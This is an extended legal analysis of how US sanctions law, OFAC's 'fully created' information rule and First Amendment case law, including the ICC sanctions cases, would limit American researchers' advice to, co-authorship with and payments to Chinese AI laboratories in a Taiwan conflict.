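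One example is President Bush's March 2003 order against Iraq, which the U.S. Code reprints. The order named accounts belonging to the Iraqi government, the central bank, two state banks and the state oil marketing organization. It excluded diplomatic funds and money that victims of terrorism were already collecting under court judgments. Bush said the rest should be used to help the Iraqi people and rebuild the country.

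When President George W. Bush confiscated Iraqi state banks' funds in 2003, he did not have to show that each bank had taken part in the fighting. His order described its targets as the Iraqi government and its "agencies, instrumentalities, or controlled entities". A President who took the same approach to China could probably confiscate a state university's American bank account or its American patents. A university that did no military work could argue that it had not joined or aided the hostilities. But the President decides whether it did, and he may show a reviewing court classified evidence that the university never sees.

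For an American partner, confiscation would be worse than a freeze. OFAC can license a project to use frozen equipment, and the Chinese owner may eventually get it back. After confiscation, the US government owns the equipment and can sell it.

### Penalties

Anyone who wilfully violates sanctions under IEEPA faces up to 20 years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million, or both, according to the regulations as reproduced by CustomsMobile. The same maximums apply to anyone who wilfully attempts a violation, conspires to commit one or helps someone else commit one.

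Adjusted for inflation, the maximum civil penalty is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction. OFAC set the $377,700 figure in a January 2025 rule (Federal Register, 2025). It still applies in 2026, as the White House budget director told federal agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (Vought, 2026).

Few mistakes would draw the maximum penalty. OFAC starts from a base penalty that depends on how serious the case is and whether the violator reported it voluntarily. If a university paid a $10,000 consulting fee to a blocked laboratory and reported it, the base penalty in a non-egregious case would be half the transaction, or $5,000. If the case was egregious and the university did not report it, the base penalty would be the maximum, $377,700. Failing to keep the required records also carries a penalty of up to $73,011.

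### What the Supreme Court took away

In 2025 President Trump used IEEPA to put tariffs on imports from almost every country, which no President had done before. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held, 6–3, that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The government had argued that the President's power under IEEPA to "regulate" imports includes the power to tax them. The Court answered that Congress grants the power to tax expressly, and that IEEPA does not mention tariffs or duties.

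The case barely affected blocking sanctions, which the law firm Bracewell (2026) describes as IEEPA's main use. The majority used them to show what the law allows, pointing to the powers to block imports and prohibit transactions and to examples such as a 2001 order that banned diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone. The President can therefore use IEEPA to ban Chinese servers outright but not to put a 1 percent tariff on them.

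Before the decision, Smith and Toussaint (2026) warned in *Tariffs and sanctions an uneasy balancing act at the Supreme Court* that a ruling against the tariffs could unsettle sanctions, depending on how the Court wrote it. Part of that worry remains because Chief Justice Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress for government actions of exceptional economic or political importance. He refused to make an exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. Mondaq's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* argues that people who challenge sanctions can now use the doctrine too.

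The challenge would probably fail, even though a block on the whole Chinese government would certainly be of exceptional economic importance. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that this part of Roberts's opinion is not binding because only two other justices joined it. Roberts also gave weight to the fact that no earlier President had used IEEPA for tariffs, whereas several have used it to block governments. And the statute expressly lets the President block property and "prohibit" transactions. Justice Jackson, who did not rely on the doctrine, concluded from the law's history that Congress meant to give the President power to "freeze and control foreign property transactions".

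Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, notes that in Justice Gorsuch's view, the major questions doctrine has less force where the President has constitutional powers of his own, which he lacks over peacetime tariffs. During a war with China, the President could claim to be acting partly as commander in chief.

The information exemption has been a more effective limit on IEEPA. As Del Terzo recounts, federal courts used it to stop the first Trump administration from banning TikTok, and Congress had to pass a separate law in 2024.

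### Current programmes and the Taiwan bills

The United States restricts dealings with China through several narrow programmes, but it does not block the Chinese government as a whole or ban services to China. The programmes include the securities ban on Chinese military companies and the October 2026 sanctions on firms tied to Linwei Ding. Others block Chinese companies and officials over hacking, human rights abuses and support for Russia's war in Ukraine. Rules issued under a 2023 national emergency restrict American investment in some Chinese AI, chip and quantum computing companies.

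The question of state universities already arises on a small scale, because in 2020 OFAC blocked the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a Chinese state organization that has its own universities.

Several bills in Congress would prepare or require much broader sanctions if China attacked Taiwan. The toughest is the U.S. Senate's *Sanctions Targeting Aggressors of Neighboring Democracies with Taiwan Act of 2026* (2026), known as the STAND with Taiwan Act. The Republican senator Dan Sullivan introduced it in March with seven co-sponsors, including the Democrat Tammy Duckworth.

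The bill would make the President decide at least every 30 days whether China was attacking or blockading Taiwan, seizing its outlying islands, or taking any of several similar actions. Plans for imminent action would count too, so sanctions could begin before an attack. Congress could also make the decision by a fast-track joint resolution. Most of the sanctions would have to follow within three days, and the President would not need to declare an emergency.

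The bill's effect on AI research would be uneven:

- **Universities.** The bill would block entities "engaged in commercial activities" for the Chinese government or Communist Party, if the government or Party partly owns them and has ultimate control of their business decisions. This is much narrower than the Iranian definition. It would probably leave out Tsinghua itself, though it might include a company that Tsinghua owns.
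- **Officials.** The bill would block all Chinese government ministers, and so the minister of education. That would not block the universities under him, but an American university could not safely sign an agreement with him.
- **Military suppliers.** The bill would block any foreign person who knowingly provides technology or services to the Chinese armed forces, which could include AI companies and university laboratories.
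- **Payments.** American banks could not process transfers to or from China. A licence would help only if the payment did not touch a Chinese account, so it would not let an American university pay a researcher's bank in Beijing.
- **Party members.** Banks also could not process unlicensed transfers that benefit members of the Chinese Communist Party. The party has about 100 million members, and this clause is not limited to people in China. Read literally, it would stop the salary of a visiting scholar in Michigan who belonged to the party.
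- **Investment.** American financial institutions, including venture capital firms, could not invest for the benefit of China's AI sector.

The bill would also let the President impose tariffs of up to 500 percent on Chinese goods, three weeks after the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA gave him no power to impose tariffs. He could waive the sanctions for a particular person for up to 90 days at a time, but only if he found that the waiver served US national security and supported Taiwan's, which would be hard to show for a joint paper on machine translation.

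In June 2026 the bill was still in the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *STAND with Taiwan Act of 2026*, and two milder bills had got further. The U.S. Congress' *Deter PRC Aggression Against Taiwan Act* would prepare sanctions without requiring them. A Senate committee approved it in October 2025 and sent it to the full Senate, according to WTFVote's *Deter PRC Aggression Against Taiwan Act*. The Republican congresswoman Young Kim introduced a House version in May 2026. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* contains similar text, which she offered in June as an amendment to a larger bill. It would give officials 180 days to set up a task force to identify military and non-military Chinese targets, so a university could be on a list of targets years before a crisis.

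The Taiwan Conflict Deterrence Act passed the House on July 21, 2025, according to the advocacy group FAPA's *U.S. House Passes “Honest Maps” Amendment; House Passes Taiwan Conflict Deterrence Act* (2025). If the President found a threat to Taiwan, the bill would require the Treasury to report on the assets of senior Chinese officials. ModernAction's *Taiwan Conflict Deterrence Act of 2025* describes how it would also cut listed officials and some of their relatives off from major American financial transactions. These measures would hardly affect researchers. In May 2026 the bill was waiting in the Senate Banking Committee. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its current term on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

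### Whether the United States could sanction China on this scale

Supporters of the bills think sanctions deter best when the target knows about them in advance. The STAND with Taiwan Act says China's leaders must understand that an invasion would bring "catastrophic economic and financial consequences". The Office of Congresswoman Young Kim (2026) adds that Xi Jinping has told his army to be ready to invade by 2027, so Washington needs its own plan. An automatic deadline might also make the threat more credible, since Beijing could not rely on the President backing down.

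The main argument against such sanctions is their cost. In 2023 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and the research firm Rhodium Group estimated that G7 sanctions on China's largest banks would put at least $3 trillion in trade and financial flows at immediate risk. China could also retaliate, for instance by withholding the rare earths that American manufacturers need. The STAND with Taiwan Act would go further than the G7 scenario, because it would require the Treasury to sanction any financial institution that deals with China's state-owned banks. Read literally, the bill would cover most of the world's large banks.

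Automatic sanctions could also weaken deterrence. If the United States imposed them because China was planning an attack, China would have less to lose by attacking. The President could end them permanently only by certifying that China had stopped such acts and renounced them for the future, so he would have little to offer in negotiations.

A President with a free choice would therefore probably start by blocking named banks, military suppliers and technology companies, and keep a government-wide block in reserve. The administration has already held back from the much smaller step of putting DeepSeek on the Entity List. Under such a plan, an American could still legally write a paper with a colleague at Tsinghua, but might not find a bank willing to transfer money for the colleague's share of the costs.

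## When advice, talks and co-writing count as a prohibited service

If OFAC blocked a Chinese AI laboratory, an American professor could still send its researchers a paper she had published. But she might break the law by telling them how to improve one of their own papers, because such help can count as a prohibited service. Two exemptions in IEEPA protect part of what researchers do, but OFAC reads the more useful one narrowly, and courts have mostly accepted that reading.

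### What the two exemptions cover

The first exemption is for personal communication. Under the U.S. Code, the President may not use IEEPA to regulate any "postal, telegraphic, telephonic, or other personal communication" unless it involves "a transfer of anything of value". Morgan Lewis' *OFAC Signals Policy Change on Holding Conferences with Sanctioned Speakers* (2024) notes that a federal court has applied the exemption to newer media in a case about TikTok, so it presumably covers email and chat.

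It is unclear what counts as "value" under this exemption. A note congratulating a colleague in Beijing on a prize is plainly exempt, but one explaining why her model keeps failing in training is less clearly so, because a company might pay well for that advice. If every useful idea counted as a thing of value, the exemption would protect little more than small talk, which Congress is very unlikely to have intended. Still, it would be risky to rely on this exemption alone when giving expert help to a blocked laboratory.

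The second, the information exemption, covers the import and export of "any information or informational materials", commercial or not, "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The statute lists publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news wires as examples. The exemption excludes acts that the espionage laws prohibit and some exports subject to export controls. The clause on export controls still cites provisions that Congress repealed in 2018, so its present reach is somewhat uncertain.

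Both exemptions limit only the powers that IEEPA gives, so in a declared war they may not limit TWEA's own ban on messages to the enemy. OFAC also says they do not automatically apply to its main terrorism programme, according to Hogan Lovells' *OFAC takes the position that certain kinds of SDN participation*, because that programme is based partly on a law for carrying out United Nations sanctions. China can veto sanctions in the UN Security Council, so this limitation should not affect a programme aimed at China itself, but it could affect a Chinese company that OFAC blocked for supplying a terrorist group.

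### How Congress wrote the information exemption

Before 1988, an embargo could also restrict foreign books and magazines. Judge Scirica (2011) wrote in *United States v. Amirnazmi* that the rules allowed Americans to import publications but required them to pay into a frozen account in the United States, so few foreign publishers would sell. After the government seized several shipments of books and magazines from embargoed countries, Congress passed the exemption.

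OFAC then decided that the exemption for "informational materials" covered only physical objects. The television network ABC had agreed to pay $8.7 million to broadcast the 1991 Pan American Games from Havana, with three quarters of the money going to the Cuban organizers. OFAC refused to allow the deal, and in the *Capital Cities* case a court in New York upheld its view that broadcasts were not exempt. A year earlier, a court in Florida had rejected OFAC's attempt to exclude original paintings from the exemption.

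In 1994 Congress overrode OFAC by adding the words "regardless of format or medium of transmission" to the exemption. The committee report said that the Treasury had interpreted the exemption "narrowly and restrictively", in ways Congress had not intended, but that the amendment addressed only "some of those restrictive interpretations". The final law left out Howard Berman's earlier proposal to protect the activities of scholars. It also did not mention the limit that now matters most to researchers, which OFAC had written into its rules in 1989.

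### "Fully created and in existence"

Under OFAC's rule, the exemption does not cover information "not fully created and in existence at the date of the transactions", "substantive or artistic alteration or enhancement" of existing material, or business consulting. The Iran regulations add examples of what remains illegal, including paying in advance for work that does not exist yet and helping to "produce or co-produce" information.

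A finished paper passes this test because the author wrote it before sending it and every reader gets the same text. Comments on a colleague's draft do not exist until the reviewer writes them, and she writes them to improve that particular draft. If OFAC blocked a Chinese laboratory and issued no licences, the rule would probably sort contact with it like this:

| Contact with the laboratory | Probable result | Reason |
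|---|---|---|
| Emailing it a published paper | Exempt | The paper is finished and the same for everyone |
| Downloading its publicly released model | Exempt, if free | The model already exists, and OFAC accepts that software can be information |
| Suggesting a new experiment for its draft paper | Prohibited | Substantive enhancement of unfinished work |
| Writing a joint paper with its staff | Prohibited | Co-production |
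| Adapting code to its private data | Prohibited | Custom work for one recipient |
| Paying in advance for a dataset it has yet to build | Prohibited | The dataset does not exist yet, and the payment would itself breach the block |

Oddly, under the rule the professor could not privately tell the laboratory about a mistake in its draft, but she could publish a paper about the same mistake and send it to the laboratory. The rule also applies to help that Americans receive from the laboratory.

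Columbia University tells its staff they need a licence to collaborate on research with anyone in a comprehensively sanctioned country, or with a blocked institution anywhere. Stony Brook University's *Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) Regulations* warns that an academic purpose does not by itself exempt an activity.

### The fight over editing Iranian papers

In September 2003 OFAC applied the rule to the editing of scientific journals. It decided that Americans who edited manuscripts from Iran might be creating "a substantively altered or enhanced product", even if they only reordered sentences or corrected grammar. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American society that publishes many of the world's engineering and computing journals, could therefore publish an Iranian paper unedited but risked breaking the rule if it corrected the punctuation.

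IEEE objected, and OFAC backed down in a letter of April 2, 2004. Miller's *US reverses journal embargo* reports that the letter allowed the society's usual "style and copy" changes for authors in four embargoed countries, but that it was unclear whether publishers with different editing practices could rely on it. In July, OFAC went further for newspapers, saying they could make an Iranian author's article more cohesive or argumentative without "substantively" altering it, though making an article more argumentative arguably does change its substance.

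Publishers and writers wanted a general rule instead of a series of letters, and several of their organizations sued OFAC in September 2004. That December, OFAC issued general licences for publishing that allowed Americans to commission, co-write and substantively edit written works with people in Iran, Cuba and Sudan.

The Iran licence, as quoted by Virgil Griffith's lawyers Klein, Axel and Buckley (2020) in *Defendant Virgil Griffith's Motion to Dismiss the Indictment*, does not cover "individualized or customized services", such as consulting or design, unless they are a necessary and ordinary part of publishing. Two researchers may therefore write up an experiment together, but one may not redesign the other's computer system, even if they describe it as work on the paper.

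OFAC did not have to issue these licences, and Klein and colleagues pointed out that its North Korea rules had no direct equivalent. Under a country-wide ban on services to China, the legality of a joint paper might depend on whether OFAC copied its Iran rules or its North Korea rules.

### Free help and custom software

If only paid work counted as a service, much scientific help would not count, because it is unpaid. This issue arose in the prosecution of Mahmoud Reza Banki, whose family in Iran had sent him about $3.4 million through a hawala, an informal network of brokers. The brokers found people who wanted to send money to Iran, had them pay Banki in the United States, and paid out matching sums in Iran. Prosecutors accused him of helping to provide a money-transfer service to Iran. Banki argued that a service required a fee and that he had not received one.

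In *United States v. Banki*, Judge Chin (2011), writing for a federal appeals court in New York, rejected the argument that only paid work counts as a service. He wrote that the embargo was meant to isolate Iran, and that free help has the same effect there as paid help. If only paid work counted, an American company could legally give an Iranian one unlimited free consulting. The court still threw out Banki's sanctions convictions because the trial judge had not told the jury that the rules exempted family remittances (FindLaw, *US v. Banki*, 2012). The case was about money transfers, but the reasoning easily extends to an unpaid scientific adviser.

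The *Amirnazmi* case concerned ChemPlan, software that combined a database of chemical processes with a tool for estimating costs. Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer with American and Iranian citizenship, sold Iran's state petrochemical company a subscription for $64,000 in 1997, and the company agreed to another for $270,000 in 2008. He also signed agreements to help build chemical plants in Iran. A jury convicted him of sanctions and other offences, and he received four years in prison.

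Amirnazmi argued on appeal that ChemPlan was information. Judge Scirica upheld the convictions and distinguished material "widely circulated in a standardized format" from "bespoke" material. OFAC can stop Americans from making something to fit one buyer's needs, but not from selling a mass-produced textbook. A technician had testified that Amirnazmi tailored each copy of ChemPlan to the customer, and Amirnazmi had offered to adapt it further for the Iranians.

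This distinction works fairly well for AI models. A model that anyone can download in identical form looks standardized, while a version that an American trained further on a blocked laboratory's data looks bespoke. But the trial judge also relied on ChemPlan users' ability to enter their own data and get customized reports. Every chatbot gives customized answers, so if that were enough, hardly any AI model would qualify as information. The appeal court put more weight on the tailoring of the software for customers, which seems more sensible.

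### The Griffith case

Virgil Griffith, a researcher with a doctorate from the California Institute of Technology, worked in Singapore for the Ethereum Foundation, which supports a widely used blockchain (a shared digital ledger that can record payments and contracts). In 2018 he heard about a cryptocurrency conference planned for Pyongyang. The State Department refused him permission to travel to North Korea, but he got a visa from the North Korean mission to the United Nations and went anyway. In April 2019 he spoke there to about 100 people.

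His lawyers said that he gave a very general talk, called "Blockchain and Peace", of a kind he gave all over the world. Nobody paid him, and he had been quoted 3,300 euros for the trip. Anyone could have found the content with a Google search. Afterwards he went to the American embassy in Singapore to report on his visit, and he later gave the FBI several interviews and his phone. According to Klein and colleagues, OFAC officials at first called his conduct a "gray area" and supported the prosecution only after prosecutors lobbied them.

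The prosecutors gave a different account of the event in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizen Who Conspired to Assist North Korea in Evading Sanctions Sentenced*. They said North Korean officials had approved the defendant's presentations, which he tailored to the audience. They said he and others explained how to launder money and evade sanctions, and answered questions from people he believed worked for the North Korean government. The prosecutors also said they could prove that he drew diagrams on a whiteboard. A diagram drawn during a talk, or an answer improvised on the spot, is hard to describe as "fully created" beforehand.

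Prosecutors also had evidence from before and after the conference. Griffith had texted a colleague that setting up an Ethereum node, a computer that helps run the network, in North Korea would "help them circumvent the current sanctions". After the trip he made plans to move cryptocurrency between North and South Korea and tried to recruit other Americans to help the North.

On January 27, 2021, Judge Castel refused to dismiss *United States of America v. Virgil Griffith* (Castel, 2021). He followed *Banki* and held that the prosecutors did not need to show that a fee was paid. He accepted OFAC's "fully created" rule, though only "provisionally", and left it to a jury to decide whether the talk was exempt information. Even if it was, Griffith could still be guilty, because the charge was conspiracy and the alleged plan went well beyond one talk. Castel also rejected Griffith's free-speech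 defence and noted that Griffith could have asked OFAC for a licence but had not.

Griffith then pleaded guilty and received 63 months in prison and a $100,000 fine. Castel had held only that the prosecutors could try to prove the talk was a prohibited service, and because of the plea they never had to. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright goes too far in reading the ruling as a finding that it was one.

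Just Security's *Recent North Korea Sanctions Arrest Raises Questions About Free Speech Rights* argued soon after the arrest that a conference talk is an obvious case of transferring information, and noted that the chief prosecutor's own press statement accused Griffith of providing "highly technical information". This is a good argument about the talk, but it does little to counter the evidence of the text messages.

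The Griffith case is a poor guide to ordinary lectures in China today, such as an American's talk in Shanghai on a method she has already published. The United States banned services to everyone in North Korea, so it hardly mattered who attended, but it has no such ban on China. Griffith had also written that his plans would help North Korea get around sanctions.

A country-wide ban would remove the first difference. The prepared part of her lecture would still have a good claim to be exempt, but her answers to the audience's questions might not. Norton Rose Fulbright advises that a talk is riskier the more technical and practically useful it is. That advice is hard for engineers to follow, because their talks are supposed to be both.

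### Inviting a sanctioned speaker

OFAC has become more relaxed about conferences where the sanctioned person is the speaker. In 2022 it refused to let an American non-profit, the Foundation for Global Political Exchange, invite several sanctioned or Hizballah-linked politicians to a discussion in Beirut, on the grounds that the speakers would be providing a service. The foundation sued, and in November 2024 OFAC reversed its decision and said the foundation didn't need a licence.

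According to Hogan Lovells, OFAC relied on the facts that the foundation ran the event itself, did not pay the speakers or give them travel, lodging or anything else of value, and did not train them. OFAC's letter also covers online events, according to Just Security's *Treasury's Reversal on Sanctions Authority Is a Victory for Free Speech*. The Middle East Studies Association's *Trump Administration Concedes U.S. Researchers may Talk with Francesca Albanese* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the Treasury likewise confirmed that a scholarly association could hold an event with Albanese, a UN expert whom the United States had sanctioned.

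An American university could use these letters to justify a public debate on AI policy with a scientist from a blocked Chinese laboratory, if it did not pay him. A technical tutorial would be harder to justify, because the 2024 letter was about political dialogue. Hogan Lovells also warns that the answer could change if the sanctioned speaker trains other people at the event, and technical teaching is much of what AI conferences are for.

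### What the end of *Chevron* may change

The courts in *Capital Cities*, *Amirnazmi* and *Griffith* decided that OFAC's reading of the exemption was reasonable, not that it was correct. Under a doctrine named after the 1984 *Chevron* case, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law, even if they would have read the law differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now decide for themselves which reading is best.

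A researcher would have a strong case under the new approach. The statute protects "any information" and does not require it to be finished. It also forbids the President to regulate information "indirectly", and a ban on helping to write it arguably does that. The 1994 committee report said that no embargo may restrict information that the First Amendment protects. If prosecuted, the researcher could also argue that courts should resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

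The government could reasonably argue that the exemption covers importing and exporting information, which most naturally means moving something that already exists, not working on a colleague's draft. Congress also knew about the "fully created" rule in 1994 and did not change it. Scirica took this as a sign that Congress accepted the rule, an argument that does not depend on *Chevron*.

IEEPA also lets the President issue regulations "prescribing definitions", and under *Loper Bright*, Congress can give an agency that kind of power. This argument is weaker than it looks because the President may define terms in order to use the powers IEEPA gives him, but the exemption describes a power IEEPA withholds. If he could define the exemption as he liked, it would not limit him much.

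The Supreme Court said that overruling *Chevron* did not by itself undo earlier decisions that relied on it, so *Amirnazmi* still binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Castel's ruling does not bind other judges. Courts in Massachusetts and California, where much American AI research happens, have more freedom to reject OFAC's rule.

Judges may still be reluctant to overrule OFAC. In July 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington accepted OFAC's view that a company can "operate" in Russia's metals sector just by buying refined metal, according to Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Endorses Broad Reach of US Sanctions* (2026). But that dispute was about whom OFAC could sanction, while the "fully created" rule narrows a limit that Congress placed on the President. A court has more reason to be suspicious when an agency narrows such a limit.

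The end of *Chevron* deference will probably help co-authors more than consultants. A court could quite easily hold that comments on a draft paper are information, especially if the authors mean to publish it. It would be much less likely to say the same about the work of an engineer who spends a month fixing a blocked laboratory's training system, because most of what she provides is labour. Until a court rules, a cautious researcher would ask OFAC for a licence before doing either kind of work.

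## How far the First Amendment protects contact with a sanctioned party

If IEEPA's exemptions did not cover a professor's advice to a blocked Chinese laboratory, she could still argue that punishing her would violate her First Amendment right to free speech. Americans have recently won several First Amendment cases over sanctions on the International Criminal Court (ICC). But none of those cases involved a war, and the Supreme Court rejected the First Amendment claim in the case closest to hers.

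Whether the ban survives a First Amendment challenge depends largely on how closely judges examine it. If it restricts speech because of its content, they apply strict scrutiny. They presume the ban is unconstitutional, and the government must prove that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which it usually fails to do. If the ban is aimed at something else and affects speech only incidentally, judges apply intermediate scrutiny. The government then has a much better chance, because the ban survives if it serves an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

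### The precedents from terrorism and embargo law

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court considered a law that makes it a crime to give "material support" to foreign groups on an official terrorist list. The plaintiffs wanted to train members of such groups to use international law and to petition the United Nations for relief. The Court ruled 6–3 that Congress could ban this training. It reasoned that help with peaceful activities can free a group's resources for violence and make the group look more legitimate.

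In *Humanitarian Law Project*, the government argued that the law mainly regulated conduct. The Court disagreed, because whether the plaintiffs could speak to the groups depended on what they said. The law barred advice based on "specialized knowledge" but allowed general remarks. By that test, an order that stops a professor from advising a laboratory on how to train its models restricts speech because of its content, so a court would apply the more demanding review. The Court applied that review in *Humanitarian Law Project* and still ruled against the plaintiffs.

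The decision covers only help given to a listed group or in coordination with it. Americans remained free to praise the groups, or to campaign independently for their causes. But the majority also said that if the dissenting judges were right, Congress could not have stopped Americans from training the Japanese government in peaceful dispute resolution during the Second World War. Government lawyers would quote that example in a case about China.

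The other precedent for the government is *Teague*, the 1968 appeals court decision that upheld a licence requirement for importing Chinese publications. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because the embargo was meant to keep American money from hostile countries, and its effect on readers was "only incidental". Another appeals court used similar reasoning in 2008 to uphold limits on American universities' programmes in Cuba. These decisions strongly support a ban on paying a Chinese laboratory. They offer less support for a ban on unpaid advice, which sends no money to China.

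*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), which also involved a Chinese publication, favours the researcher. A federal law required the post office to hold foreign mail that officials considered "communist political propaganda" unless the recipient returned a card asking for it. The post office held back a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to an American, Corliss Lamont. The Supreme Court struck the law down because even having to return the card burdened his right to receive the magazine. The decision is compatible with *Teague* because the postal law singled out mail for its political content and the embargo did not. *Lamont* would help an American who wanted to receive a Chinese colleague's work, because it protects the reader's own right to receive material.

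### The International Criminal Court cases

President Trump first sanctioned ICC officials in 2020, over an investigation that included American personnel in Afghanistan. President Biden revoked the sanctions in 2021, and Trump imposed new ones in February 2025 after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. Both of Trump's orders relied on IEEPA and banned services "by, to, or for the benefit of" a sanctioned person. Blocking orders commonly use this wording, so an order against a Chinese AI laboratory would probably use it too.

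The Americans who challenged the orders were mostly advisers and scholars whose work was quite similar to scientific consulting. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maine's *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) describes two of them. Matthew Smith, who runs a human rights organization, had given the ICC evidence of crimes against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. After the 2025 sanctions order, he withheld evidence an investigator had requested. Akila Radhakrishnan, a lawyer, stopped her work with Afghan partners to supply evidence of sexual and gender-based crimes by the Taliban.

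Furman (2025), in *Rona v. Trump*, describes two law professors who went further. Lisa Davis, who had trained ICC prosecutors and drafted one of their policies, stopped advising them and withdrew a forthcoming publication. Gabor Rona dropped plans for legal briefs and blog posts, and stopped expressing certain opinions about the court in his classes. OFAC had not started enforcement proceedings against any of the plaintiffs, according to Global Sanctions' *US district court judgments on First Amendment freedom of speech rights* (2025), but they were afraid of what the word "services" might cover.

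Judge Failla decided the first case, *Open Society Justice Initiative v. Trump*, in 2021. She applied strict scrutiny because the order restricted speech "if, and only if" it benefited the sanctioned officials. The government said it wanted to stop the ICC from prosecuting Americans and their allies, but the order banned help with any of the officials' work. Failla added that the order would probably fail intermediate scrutiny too.

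In *Smith v. Trump*, Judge Torresen did not decide whether the 2025 order was based on content, because she found it would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny. The government had not explained how advice about Myanmar or Bangladesh could affect its interest in protecting Americans and Israelis. She contrasted the order with earlier IEEPA orders that courts had upheld because they were narrowly aimed at terrorist funding.

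Judge Furman applied strict scrutiny in *Rona*. He noted that the order seemed to forbid help even with investigations the United States had supported, such as the one in Ukraine. The government replied that a broad ban gave it leverage over the prosecutor. Furman answered that this reasoning would let the President suppress any speech to discourage conduct he disliked.

In *Rona*, Furman relied on *Humanitarian Law Project* to hold that the order restricted speech because of its content. But the government had won that case in 2010, so he also had to explain why it should lose this one. He wrote that the Supreme Court had specific findings from Congress and a sworn statement from the executive branch to support the claim that all contributions to terrorist groups further terrorism. In *Rona* the government offered "no comparable record" and mostly asked the court to trust it. A government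 at war with China could probably produce a much better record.

| Case | Scrutiny | Relief | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Open Society Justice Initiative v. Trump* (2021) | Strict | Temporary, for the plaintiffs | Ended in 2021 without an appeal, after Biden revoked the order |
| *Smith v. Trump* (July 2025) | Intermediate | Temporary, for two people | Pending in the trial court |
| *Rona v. Trump* (July 2025) | Strict | Permanent, for two people | Closed |
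| *L.C. v. Trump* (May 2026) | Strict | Temporary, against the sanctions on one UN expert | Largely suspended in June 2026 during the government's appeal |

*Rona* ended with a judgment in August 2025, and the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Gabor Rona and Lisa Davis v. Donald J. Trump et al* lists no appeal. In *Smith*, the trial court refused in September 2026 to dismiss the plaintiffs' central claims, according to the ACLU's *Court Denies Trump Administration's Bid to Dismiss Case Challenging ICC Sanctions* (2026).

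The orders in *Smith* and *Rona* protect only the four people who sued. Anyone else who wanted to advise the ICC prosecutor still faced the same penalties. A researcher with a colleague in a blocked Chinese laboratory would likewise have to bring her own case. Both courts took more than three months to rule, so she might wait a while.

Furman ruled on the sanctions again in November 2026. The plaintiffs were two American advocacy groups. When they sued, JURIST's *US advocacy organizations sue Trump administration, allege ICC sanctions violate First Amendment* (2026) reported that they had censored themselves because they did not know what counted as a service. Common Dreams' *'Landmark' Ruling Bars Trump From Punishing Americans Who Work With ICC* (2026) presents the decision as protecting Americans generally, while The Jerusalem Post's *US judge bars sanctions on human rights orgs for working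 with ICC* describes it as protecting the two groups. The narrower description seems more likely to be right, because the Supreme Court held in 2025 that judges should normally give relief only to the plaintiffs before them. Four other organizations, including Human Rights Watch, sued in August 2026, seeking a ruling against the whole sanctions programme, according to Just Security's *New International Criminal Court Sanctions and the Threat to U.S. Democracy*.

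### Foreigners abroad

*L.C. v. Trump* concerned whether a sanctioned foreigner has free-speech rights of her own. The United States had sanctioned Francesca Albanese, the UN expert on the Palestinian territories, after she recommended that the ICC prosecute Israeli officials and American executives. The UN would not let her sue, so her husband and daughter did. In their own case, Smith and Radhakrishnan attached Judge Leon's resulting opinion to *Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026).

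Leon accepted that foreigners abroad generally have no rights under the US Constitution. He made an exception for Albanese because she had lived in the United States, owned a home in Washington and had an American daughter. He then held that the sanctions probably violated the First Amendment, since she had only offered opinions that did not bind the ICC.

The government appealed, and on June 15, 2026, the appeals court let it enforce the sanctions again while the case continued, except against conduct that OFAC had already licensed for her family. The order does not explain its reasoning on free speech. In a separate statement in the D.C. Circuit's *Cali v. Trump* (2026), two of the three judges wrote that the First Amendment does not protect what foreigners say abroad, whatever ties they have to the United States. The appeal was still pending in late August, according to Just Security.

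A professor at Tsinghua would therefore have little chance of using the First Amendment to challenge US sanctions imposed on him for work in Beijing. A Chinese student in Berkeley has a better claim, because foreigners inside the United States can have constitutional rights. Foreigners abroad can still invoke the Fifth Amendment, which guarantees fair legal procedure, to protect property in the United States. A blocked laboratory might use it to contest the freezing of its New York bank account. But one of the main precedents concerned an "alien friend", and a court might treat an enemy differently in a declared war.

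An American co-author could still sue over her own right to speak to the Tsinghua professor and cite *Lamont* for her right to hear from him. Even if she won, he would probably remain under sanctions. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law points out that the court's order in *Smith* did not lift the sanctions on foreigners.

### Advising a blocked Chinese laboratory during a war

In a war over Taiwan, the government would have a much stronger security interest than in the ICC cases. Most judges would readily accept that the United States may keep American expertise from an army firing on American ships. The dispute would be about how much speech the government has to ban to do that.

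Suppose OFAC blocks a Chinese laboratory and an American professor wants to help it improve a model that reads chest X-rays. The order bans all services to the laboratory, even those unrelated to the fighting. The professor could argue, as the ICC plaintiffs did, that most of the speech the order bans is irrelevant to the government's purpose.

This argument is weaker for AI than it was for legal advice. Evidence about the Taliban does not help a prosecutor arrest an Israeli minister, but a method that makes an X-ray model more accurate may also help a military model find ships in satellite images. Even if the method had no military use, the government could argue that free help with medical AI lets the laboratory move its own engineers to weapons work. The Supreme Court accepted much the same reasoning in *Humanitarian Law Project*.

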